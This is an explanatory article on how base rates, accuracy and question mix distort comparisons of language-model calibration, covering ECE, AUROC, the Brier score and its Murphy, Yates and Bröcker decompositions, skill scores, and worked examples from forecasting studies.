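# Separating base rate effects from skill when comparing the calibration of AI models

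## What are calibration, resolution and base rates, and how do they get mixed up?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Meteorologists developed much of the theory, and researchers now apply it to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can give a probability for nearly anything. One model may be reported as better calibrated than another because it judges its evidence better, or only because it faced more predictable events, got more answers right, or kept its probabilities in a range that made good calibration easier.

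### Two settings

Language models state probabilities in two settings. The first is event forecasting, in which a model receives a question about the future, or about something that happened after its training data end, and gives the probability that the answer is "yes". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 such questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.8 that a central bank will cut rates in March. The outcome is 1 if the bank cuts rates and 0 if it doesn't.

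In self-report, the model answers a question and gives the probability that its answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a multiple-choice question on which a model puts 0.46 on its answer, C. The right answer is A, so the outcome is 0. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that the model computes for each answer letter and rescaled them to sum to one. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Other researchers ask the model to state a percentage.

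### Calibration and its usual measure

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p it states, the outcome is positive in a share p of the cases where it states p. Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), then plot each bin's observed frequency of positive outcomes against its average stated probability. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If it is overconfident in its answers, points fall below the diagonal.

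The same models can be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a test called LifeEval, models were overconfident on the hardest tasks, where their stated confidence averaged 34.2%. On much easier tasks, they stated 80.5% confidence but had a 92.0% probability of being right. Their confidence fell as tasks got harder, but by less than their probability of being right. Whether these models look overconfident or underconfident overall therefore depends on the test's mix of hard and easy items.

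Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N the total number of cases, acc_b the share of positive outcomes in the bin and conf_b the mean stated probability. Say a model gives 0.9 to sixty answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.6 to forty answers, of which 24 are right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Because the formula takes absolute values, an ECE of 0.06 could come from a model that was too confident or one that was too cautious. It is also only an estimate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) points out that nobody can estimate the true ECE with guaranteed accuracy without further assumptions.

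### Discrimination and resolution

A model can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence scores carry no information about which answers are correct. If it is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to give positive cases higher probabilities than negative ones. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same reason for reporting a measure of discrimination alongside the ECE.

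That measure is usually the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which comes from signal detection theory. The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one.

AUROC = (number of positive–negative pairs in the right order + half the ties) / (number of all such pairs)

A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ordering. Steyvers and colleagues found values between 0.746 and 0.781 for the internal confidence of three models. People who read the same models' explanations and guessed whether the answers were right scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

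Resolution is closely related to discrimination. It measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of cases that were given different probabilities. If events given a 20% probability happen 5% of the time and events given a 60% probability happen 90% of the time, calibration is poor but resolution is high. Halving every stated probability would ruin good calibration, but it wouldn't change the AUROC, or the resolution if the groups stay the same.

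A model's confidence signals can have similar calibration but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with a signal based on behavioural consensus and one read from inside the model. The three ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, so anyone looking only at ECE would have called the signals equivalent. But the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled ECEs came from somewhat different question sets for each signal, so they are not a clean comparison.

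### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and lower is better. Stating 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the score for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large as the modern ones. His example had ten forecasts and three rainy days. On the modern scale, the forecaster scored about 0.095, while stating 0.3 every day would have given 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

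Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not beat by shading their numbers. Suppose an event has true probability q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q. A score with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule: honesty is the only best policy. The logarithmic score, o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p), has it too (there, higher is better). Plain accuracy does not, since 0.55 and 0.95 both count as a "yes". Nor does the ECE, as the constant forecast of 0.75 shows.

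The Brier score responds to calibration, resolution and the base rate all at once, and a standard decomposition splits it into exactly those parts. An example from Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, shows how differently the measures can judge the same forecasts. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one comes out as Pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to five front-runners, among them the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Working out the three measures gives:

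| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 0.0085 |

The second forecast is more useful but scores worse on calibration, partly because the sample is a single conclave. Either one of the five front-runners becomes Pope or none does, so the observed frequency in the 10% bin can only be 20% or zero, and neither matches the forecast.

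### Two kinds of base rate

A base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome is positive. What counts as positive differs between the two settings, which causes much of the trouble in comparing models.

In event forecasting, a positive outcome means that the event happened. The models' forecasts don't affect this, so the base rate is a property of the question set and is the same for every model that answers the same questions. Li and colleagues calculated the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate on events after the Claude models' assumed training cutoffs. It was 0.216 for five of their six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.217, because that model gave usable answers to only 1,152 questions, compared with about 1,500 for the others, so the score was calculated on a different set of questions.

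In self-report, a positive outcome means that the model's answer was right, so the base rate is the model's own accuracy. If two models answer the same 100 questions and one gets 90 right while the other gets 60, their base rates are 0.9 and 0.6. If each model stated its own accuracy as its confidence on every question, their Brier scores would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The gap would be large even though neither model had shown any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

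Psychologists encountered this problem well before anyone tested language models. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways to measure how well people judge their own performance. It separates "type 1" analysis, which compares responses with the state of the world, from "type 2" analysis, which compares confidence with whether the response was correct. Task difficulty affects type 2 measures, so the same person appears to have better self-knowledge on an easy task than on a hard one.

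The same numbers can belong to both settings. A forecast of 0.3 that a bill will pass is also a confidence of 0.7 in the answer "it will not pass". Rewriting every forecast this way leaves the Brier score unchanged, because both the probability and the outcome flip. But the base rate changes from the share of bills that pass to the share of calls the model got right, which differs from model to model. Anyone who reports a score relative to "the base rate" therefore has to specify which one.

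### Three ways to be misled

A difference in measured calibration between two models can come from three things other than better judgement.

- The models may have faced a different event mix, that is, questions of different topics, difficulty and base rates. Paleka and colleagues warn that Brier scores are not comparable across base rates, so equal skill can earn unequal scores.
- The models may differ in accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that a model with more correct answers can get a better ECE and Brier score while its confidence behaves no better, and that rankings often flip once they control for this.
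- The models may spread their stated confidence differently over the scale. Estimates of calibration error depend on that spread, and Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, find that such estimates do not always identify the better calibrated model.

Giving both models the same questions removes differences in the mix of events they forecast. The models can still differ in accuracy when they report confidence in their own answers, and in how widely their confidence varies in either setting.

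### Who compares models, and what depends on it

Forecasting benchmarks are the most visible use of these scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares the two groups across different questions, using a statistical adjustment. The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and bots directly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

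Other comparisons involve only models. Yang and colleagues compare small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with models that do not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) varies the prompt and reports that, on a hard multiple-choice test, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy across the prompt variants that gave enough readable answers. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different reward rules, and finds that similar gains in Brier score can come from less bias, more information or less noise.

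Some of these numbers are used to decide when a model should act alone. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies a model that can either carry out its own decision or pass the case to a human. If a human check costs c and a mistake costs w, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, where p is the probability that the model is right. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above 1 − c/w. If a mistake costs four times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.75. A model that overstates its chances by ten points will then act on cases where its real chance of being right is only 0.65.

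Averages can hide this kind of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the behaviour of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But in individual conditions, the inferred estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator who trusted the average would have run needless checks on loan applications and missed mistakes on toxic comments.

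How much the causes of a score matter depends on the decision. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) measures what share of student answers a model could grade unsupervised while keeping accuracy above a set target. One model's share may be larger because its confidence better tracks whether its grades are correct, or just because it grades more accurately. A school that wants to save marking time can choose the model with the larger share without knowing the cause. A developer who wants to know if a new prompt or fine-tune has made the model's confidence more informative needs to separate the two causes.

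## How does the Brier score split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty?

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to write the Brier score as three terms:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

The reliability term (REL) is the part of the score that comes from miscalibration, so despite its name, a high value means poor reliability. The resolution term (RES) measures resolution, so a high value is good. The uncertainty term (UNC) depends only on the base rate.

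### Deriving the three terms

The decomposition first groups together all forecasts of the same probability. Group k contains n_k forecasts of probability p_k, and a share ō_k of their outcomes are positive. There are N forecasts in total, and ō is the base rate, the share of all N outcomes that are positive.

Take one case in group k, with outcome o. The error p_k − o is the sum of p_k − ō_k and ō_k − o, so its square is

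(p_k − o)² = (p_k − ō_k)² + (ō_k − o)² + 2(p_k − ō_k)(ō_k − o)

Now average over the group. The last part vanishes, because the deviations of the outcomes from their own mean sum to zero. The middle part becomes ō_k(1 − ō_k), the variance of a set of zeros and ones. Adding up the groups, each weighted by its size, gives

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − ō_k)² + Σ (n_k/N) ō_k(1 − ō_k)

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published this two-part split in 1963. The first sum is REL. The second is the variation in outcomes within the groups, which is zero only if every group is all positive or all negative. Although the second sum is calculated only from outcomes, the forecaster influences it by deciding which cases go into which group, as Yates (1982) points out in *External Correspondence*.

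Murphy's version separates the forecaster's contribution from the variation that was there anyway. If all cases sat in a single group, the variance of their outcomes would be ō(1 − ō). Sorting them into groups divides this variance into a part within groups and a part between groups:

ō(1 − ō) = Σ (n_k/N) ō_k(1 − ō_k) + Σ (n_k/N)(ō_k − ō)²

The left side is UNC and the last sum is RES. The variation within groups is therefore UNC − RES, and putting that into Sanders's formula gives Murphy's, with

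REL = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − ō_k)²

RES = Σ (n_k/N)(ō_k − ō)²

UNC = ō(1 − ō)

Readers of the older literature have to watch the names. Sanders called the variation within groups "resolution", and for him lower was better.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of 50 events, and 15 of them happen. It gives 0.8 to each of another 50, and 35 happen. The observed frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7, and the base rate is 0.5.

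REL = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01

RES = 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04

UNC = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Brier score = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22

Calculating the Brier score directly gives the same result. In 30 cases the model favored the wrong outcome, and the squared error was 0.8² = 0.64. In the other 70 the squared error was 0.2² = 0.04. The mean is (30 × 0.64 + 70 × 0.04)/100 = 0.22.

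The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all forecasts in a group are the same number. This is easy to arrange when a model states percentages in multiples of ten. Probabilities read from tokens rarely repeat, so analysts put them into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binning adds two terms, the variance of the forecasts within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. They used 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature with a Brier score of 0.19. With a single bin, reliability and resolution were both zero, so the three usual terms came to 0.25. The gap between this sum and the Brier score narrowed as they added bins, but binning and small samples also bias the estimates of reliability and resolution.

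### Calibration without skill

In the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, the forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has one group of forecasts. Its stated probability and observed frequency are both 0.01, so REL is zero. RES is also zero, because there is no other group whose frequency could differ. The second forecaster, who favours five front-runners, has two groups.

| Forecast | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
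|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

Miscalibration worsens the second forecaster's Brier score by 0.0005, but resolution improves it by 0.0019. The second forecaster beat the constant forecast only because a front-runner won. If an outsider had won, the second forecaster's score would have been 0.0104, worse than the constant forecast's. Before the conclave, the second forecast had the better expected score as long as the chance of a front-runner winning was above about 28%, and the forecaster put that chance at 50%.

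Yates gives a more extreme contrast, with two stock analysts. When Analyst A says there is a 20% chance that a price will rise, it rises 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, it rises 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, the price always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. A is perfectly calibrated, but B is more useful to an investor, who could profit by buying whenever B says 20% and selling whenever B says 70%. If both analysts use their two numbers equally often, A's Brier score is 0.185 and B's is much worse, at 0.565. B's REL is 0.565, while B's RES is 0.25, the highest possible value.

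Anyone with a record of B's forecasts can correct the numbers, but they can't turn a forecast of 1% for every cardinal into a list of favourites. This is why Yates considered resolution the more fundamental skill and complained that psychologists studied little except calibration. Sanders had found in 1973 that miscalibration typically contributed much less to the Brier score of weather forecasts than the variation left within groups. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than forecasts for the next day largely because they had less resolution.

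REL and RES can also show what someone has learned. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices viewed images of white blood cells, half of them cancerous, and judged the probability that each cell was cancerous. One group practised while seeing an image classifier's cautious probabilities. In a later test without the classifier, this group's REL had fallen by 0.020 from about 0.063. Its RES had risen by 0.010, but that was not clearly more than in the groups that had seen other displays, so the group had mainly learned to state less extreme probabilities.

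### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability, resolution and uncertainty all come from the Brier scores of three forecasts for the same questions: the forecast as issued, a recalibrated forecast that replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group, and a baseline forecast that always states the base rate.

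REL = Brier(issued) − Brier(recalibrated)

RES = Brier(baseline) − Brier(recalibrated)

UNC = Brier(baseline)

For the hundred questions above, the issued forecast scores 0.22, the recalibrated forecast (with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7) scores 0.21, and the baseline scores 0.25. REL is the 0.01 that the model added to its score by assigning the wrong probabilities to its groups. RES is the 0.04 difference between the baseline and the recalibrated forecast.

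These equations also work with other recalibration methods and baselines, but the values change. Siegert decomposed 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Recalibrating with five bins gave a REL of 0.022, and a smooth logistic curve gave 0.010. The bins followed the data more closely, so recalibrating with them removed more miscalibration.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Siegert argues that the plain base rate is often a poor baseline, since even a forecaster with no better information could use trends and seasons. For forecasts of the temperature itself, scored with a rule suited to continuous quantities, he replaced the long-term distribution with a baseline that used the previous year's temperature. Measured resolution fell by almost half, while the reliability term stayed the same.

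*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses isotonic regression so that the analyst doesn't have to choose a recalibration method. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting recalibration in which a higher stated probability never becomes a lower recalibrated one. The algorithm merges neighbouring groups that violate this condition. The resulting miscalibration and discrimination terms cannot be negative, and they equal Murphy's REL and RES if the observed frequencies never fall as the stated probabilities rise. For Analyst B the frequencies do fall, so the algorithm would merge both groups and give zero discrimination, whereas Murphy's formula gives the maximum.

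Dimitriadis and his colleagues applied the method to four kinds of rain forecast for Niamey, Niger, on 86 days. The last column shows the score after recalibration, which is the issued score minus miscalibration.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 52 weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.200 |
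| Climatological reference forecast | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.212 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.189 |

Uncertainty is the same in every row because all four methods were scored on the same days. The ensemble, from a world-leading weather centre, had the worst Brier score, worse than stating the base rate every day. But it had the second-best discrimination, and after recalibration it would beat two of the other three methods. The statistical correction removed most of its miscalibration but also some of its discrimination. The recalibrated scores are too favourable because the recalibration was fitted to the same 86 days used for scoring.

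### Other proper scores

The Brier score is not special in this respect. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. Let s(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster who states p when the true probability is q, with lower scores being better. Bröcker defines two quantities:

entropy: e(q) = s(q, q)

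divergence: d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q)

The entropy is the expected score of an honest forecaster who knows the true probability. The divergence is the extra penalty for stating p instead. With averages taken over all forecasts, the decomposition is

score = average of d(p_k, ō_k) − average of d(ō, ō_k) + e(ō)

The three parts are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)², and substituting these gives Murphy's formula.

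For the logarithmic score, it is convenient to reverse the sign so that lower is better. A forecast of p then costs −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The terms are

REL = Σ (n_k/N) [ō_k log(ō_k/p_k) + (1 − ō_k) log((1 − ō_k)/(1 − p_k))]

RES = Σ (n_k/N) [ō_k log(ō_k/ō) + (1 − ō_k) log((1 − ō_k)/(1 − ō))]

UNC = −ō log ō − (1 − ō) log(1 − ō)

The expressions in square brackets are Kullback–Leibler divergences, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, the hundred questions give REL = 0.028, RES = 0.082 and UNC = 0.693, so the score is 0.639.

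The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model states 0 for an event that then happens, its logarithmic score is infinite, however good its other forecasts are. Yates preferred the Brier score for this reason. The decomposition puts all of that penalty in REL, while RES and UNC stay finite.

Two proper scores can also rank two models differently on resolution. According to Bröcker, this cannot happen when one forecaster is "sufficient" for the other, meaning that someone could imitate the other's forecasts, with all their statistical properties, by adding random noise to the sufficient forecaster's. The sufficient forecaster then has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. But if one model is better at spotting near-certainties and another at sorting the doubtful cases, neither is sufficient for the other, and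 the ranking may depend on the score. Even with equal resolution, two sets of probabilities may not be equally useful. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that they can support opposite decisions when the threshold for acting changes.

### The covariance decomposition

Murphy's terms require groups of forecasts. Yates derived a decomposition that does without them:

Brier score = Var(o) + Var(p) + (p̄ − ō)² − 2 Cov(p, o)

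Var(o) is the variance of the outcomes, which equals UNC. Var(p) is the variance of the stated probabilities, and p̄ is their mean. The squared difference between p̄ and ō measures how far the forecasts are too high or too low on average, which is called calibration in the large. The covariance is positive if the forecaster tends to give higher probabilities to positive cases. It equals UNC times the gap between the mean probability for positive cases and the mean for negative ones.

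In the hundred questions those two means are 0.62 and 0.38, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06. Var(p) is 0.09 and the average bias is 0. The score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.22, as before.

This formula separates average bias from other kinds of miscalibration, which Murphy's does not. The model in the example stated 0.2 and 0.8 where 0.3 and 0.7 would have been right, so its probabilities were too extreme. If it had stated 0.4 and 0.8, every probability would have been 0.1 too high. REL is 0.01 in both cases, but the squared average bias is zero in the first and 0.01 in the second, where it accounts for all the miscalibration.

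Yates also divided Var(p) into the variance needed to separate positive from negative cases and the excess, which is scatter unrelated to the outcomes. He asked 38 people at two universities to forecast 20 college basketball games, of which the home team won 65%. Only nine scored better than 0.2275, the score for always forecasting 65%. On average, their forecasts varied about ten times as much as the gap between positive and negative cases required.

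The best forecaster in this group had a Brier score of 0.176 and the worst had 0.369. The best forecaster's probabilities were 28 points higher for home teams that won than for those that lost, while the worst forecaster's were slightly lower for the winners. The worst also had far more excess scatter. Average bias does not explain the difference in scores, because the best forecaster rated home teams 16 points too low and the worst only 12. The bias-information-noise model, which researchers use to compare prompts and fine-tunes, is based on similar distinctions.

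Yates's formula has one awkward feature. Var(p) raises the score, so a forecaster should apparently keep it low, but a forecaster who reduces it to zero gives the same probability every time and loses the covariance as well. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, avoids this by regrouping the terms:

Brier score = (σ_p − σ_o)² + 2(σ_p σ_o − Cov(p, o)) + (p̄ − ō)²

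Here σ_p and σ_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. Vieira calls the three terms variance mismatch, covariance deficit and calibration in the large. None can be negative, and all three are zero only for a perfect forecaster, whose probabilities vary exactly as much as the outcomes do. For the hundred questions, the terms are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.

However, matching the variance of the outcomes is a poor goal for an imperfect forecaster. Recalibrating the model's forecasts to 0.3 and 0.7 improves the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21 but raises the variance mismatch from 0.04 to 0.09. Well-calibrated forecasts that are less than certain always vary less than the outcomes, so a large mismatch is not evidence of miscalibration. The base rate also affects two of Vieira's terms through σ_o. Murphy's version is more convenient for comparisons between question sets because it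 keeps UNC separate.

Yates's algebra also shows that REL and RES are not independent:

REL = Var(p) + (p̄ − ō)² − 2 Cov(p, o) + RES

If a new prompt changes only the probability a model assigns to each group of questions, resolution (RES) stays the same. If the prompt moves questions from one group to another, reliability and resolution will usually both change.

### Skill scores and the ceiling on resolution

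Yates imagines two diagnosticians who have seen different patients. Diagnostician A has a Brier score of 0.13 and Diagnostician B has 0.23, where lower is better. The disease was present in 10% of A's patients and 45% of B's, so stating the base rate for every patient would have given A a score of 0.09 and B a score of 0.2475. A did worse than that baseline and B did better, even though A has the better raw score.

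A skill score puts such comparisons on a common scale. It is the forecaster's improvement over a baseline as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring. If the baseline forecast is the set's own base rate, then

skill score = 1 − Brier score/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC

Diagnostician A's skill score is −0.44 and B's is 0.07. The model with the hundred questions gets (0.04 − 0.01)/0.25 = 0.12, and the forecaster who picked out five cardinals gets 0.14. These two skill scores are close even though the Brier scores, 0.22 and 0.0085, are very different.

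A forecaster with a skill score of zero may still have useful knowledge, because matching the base rate requires some. Most people have no idea what share of personal loans end in default, as Yates remarks, and would do much worse than the base rate if they had to guess it. Forecasters also have to state their probabilities before anyone knows the base rate of the set, so a model that states 0.3 every time gets a negative skill score if 20% of the events happen. The skill score is not strictly proper, because its divisor depends on the outcomes, but this matters little in large sets.

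Raw values of RES are not comparable between question sets with different base rates, because RES cannot exceed UNC, which depends on the base rate. UNC minus RES is the variation left within the groups, which cannot be negative. The maximum RES is therefore 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. At a 1% base rate, someone who correctly named the next Pope with certainty would have a RES of 0.0099, about a quarter of the mediocre model's RES on its hundred questions.

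RES cannot exceed UNC, so dividing RES by UNC puts it on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecaster's groups account for. It is 0.16 for the hundred questions, 0.19 for the forecast with five front-runners and 1 for the clairvoyant.

The ratio RES/UNC still depends on the base rate. Suppose a warning sign comes before 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't, and a model's forecast is always the correct probability given the sign. Its AUROC is 0.8 at any base rate, but RES/UNC is 0.36 when half the events happen and 0.17 when a tenth do. The sign separates events that happen from those that don't equally well in both cases, but it accounts for a smaller share of the variance when events are rare.

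Mixing categories with different base rates causes a different problem, because a model can appear skilled by knowing only those rates. Suppose half the questions come from a category in which 10% of events happen and half from one in which 90% do. A model that always states the category's base rate has a REL of 0, a RES of 0.16 and a UNC of 0.25. Its RES/UNC is 0.64, even though it cannot distinguish between questions in the same category. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn of this effect in weather forecasts pooled from many places and dates, where differences in climate can be mistaken for skill. Knowing the categories may be useful, but this model's skill score would be zero against a baseline that stated each category's own base rate.

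In self-report, the base rate is the model's own accuracy, so two models that answer the same questions can have different ceilings on resolution. Dividing resolution by UNC compares each model with its own ceiling, but the tasks still differ, because a very accurate model has to pick out a few errors among many right answers, while a weaker model makes errors more often.

Yates doubted that the terms meant much for factual questions, because a person who could perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones would have to know the right answers already. This argument holds when there are only two options, since recognising a wrong answer reveals the right one, but it fails for open questions, where a model can assign low confidence to a guess without being able to produce the right answer.

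## How does the mix of events change scores when forecasting ability stays the same?

A forecaster who states the correct base rate b for every question has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), the same formula as UNC. The expected score is 0.25 for events that happen 50% of the time, 0.16 for events that happen 20% of the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. The forecaster knows only the base rate in each case, so the different scores don't come from differences in ability.

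The mix of questions can therefore change a score on its own. If this forecaster answers 80 questions about events with a 50% chance and 20 about events with a 5% chance, its expected score is 0.21. If it answers 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second, its expected score is 0.088.

Whether a Brier score is good depends on how often the events being forecast happen. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi and described a score of 0.20 as good calibration and 0.33 as poor. But if a fifth of the events in a set happen, anyone who says 20% every time will score 0.16. Someone who says 50% for every fair coin flip will score 0.25, despite being perfectly calibrated.

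### Rare events leave little to gain

The formula also limits how much a forecaster can gain from knowing more. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who knows only the two rates scores about 0.149 overall. A second predicts every rare event perfectly but still says 50% for each coin flip, and scores 0.125. A third knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10 overall.

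The third forecaster is far from perfect, since a calibrated forecaster can reach a score of 0.15 by sorting the coin flips into two halves, one with events that happen 18% of the time and the other with events that happen 82% of the time. Sorting them into halves with rates of 28% and 72% would be enough to match perfect foresight about the rare events.

Paleka and his colleagues also claim that no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. Telling those apart improves the expected score by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. For events with base rate b, perfect foresight improves the score by b(1 − b) compared with always forecasting b, which is less than 0.01 only if b is below about 1%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the claim is right for events rarer than about 1%, but not for 5% events.

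The logarithmic score gives rare events more weight. Under it, perfect foresight gains 0.199 per rare event, and sorting the coin flips into the 18% and 82% groups gains 0.216 per coin flip, so the two forecasters nearly tie. Neither score accounts for the stakes. Someone who worries about pandemics may prefer the forecaster who is perfect on rare events, whatever the averages are.

### Scoring against true probabilities

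If an analyst knew the true probability q of each event, they could subtract q(1 − q), the part of the expected Brier score that no forecaster can avoid. For a forecast f, that would leave only (f − q)². Real events happen once, so nobody can observe q. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) instead estimate q for events in simulated worlds, including an open-source version of SimCity and the strategy game FreeCiv. They run a game to a chosen point, give the model a written report on the game's state, and ask it about later events. Then they replay the game 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers and use the share of replays in which an event happens as their estimate of q. They call (f − q)² the excess Brier score.

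This removes q(1 − q), but the mix of questions still affects which models look good. All 24 models that Lee and colleagues tested overestimated the probability of rare events. In the strategy game, rare events had a mean probability of 2%, while the models' mean forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Nine models beat the base rate on these questions, and these had the lowest forecasts overall. Their low forecasts also made them less accurate on events of middling probability, which the models tended to underestimate. A test with more rare events would therefore favor models that give low probabilities to everything, even after the analyst subtracts the unavoidable part of the score.

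### A better Brier score without more skill

Li and colleagues provide an example with real events. They drew their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 Polymarket questions settled between 2021 and 2026, and sorted them into nine categories such as sports, weather and geopolitics. They tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, all released in 2024 or 2025. About half the questions were settled by the end of 2024 and the rest from 30 June 2025 onwards. They left out the six months in between to separate events that might appear in the models' training data from those that should not.

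The published Murphy decomposition is for an unspecified version of Opus. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the last row can be derived from the others.

| | Older events | Newer events | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 | −0.014 |
| REL | 0.023 (0.016 to 0.034) | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.021) | −0.011 |
| RES | 0.048 (0.040 to 0.061) | 0.034 (0.027 to 0.045) | −0.014 |
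| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Skill score | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Opus's Brier score improved by 0.014, but UNC fell by 0.018, which corresponds to the base rate moving from 37% to 31%, or from 63% to 69%. Better calibration improved the score by 0.011, and lower resolution worsened it by 0.014. Compared with a forecaster who always stated the base rate, Opus did no better on the newer events than on the older ones.

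Li and his colleagues conclude that Opus was better calibrated on newer events but discriminated less well between them. The evidence for both changes is borderline. The confidence intervals for older and newer events overlap on both REL and RES. That doesn't rule out a real difference, and a rough calculation from the interval widths puts each change at about two standard errors. Forecasts for the older events may also have had higher resolution because the model remembered some of the outcomes.

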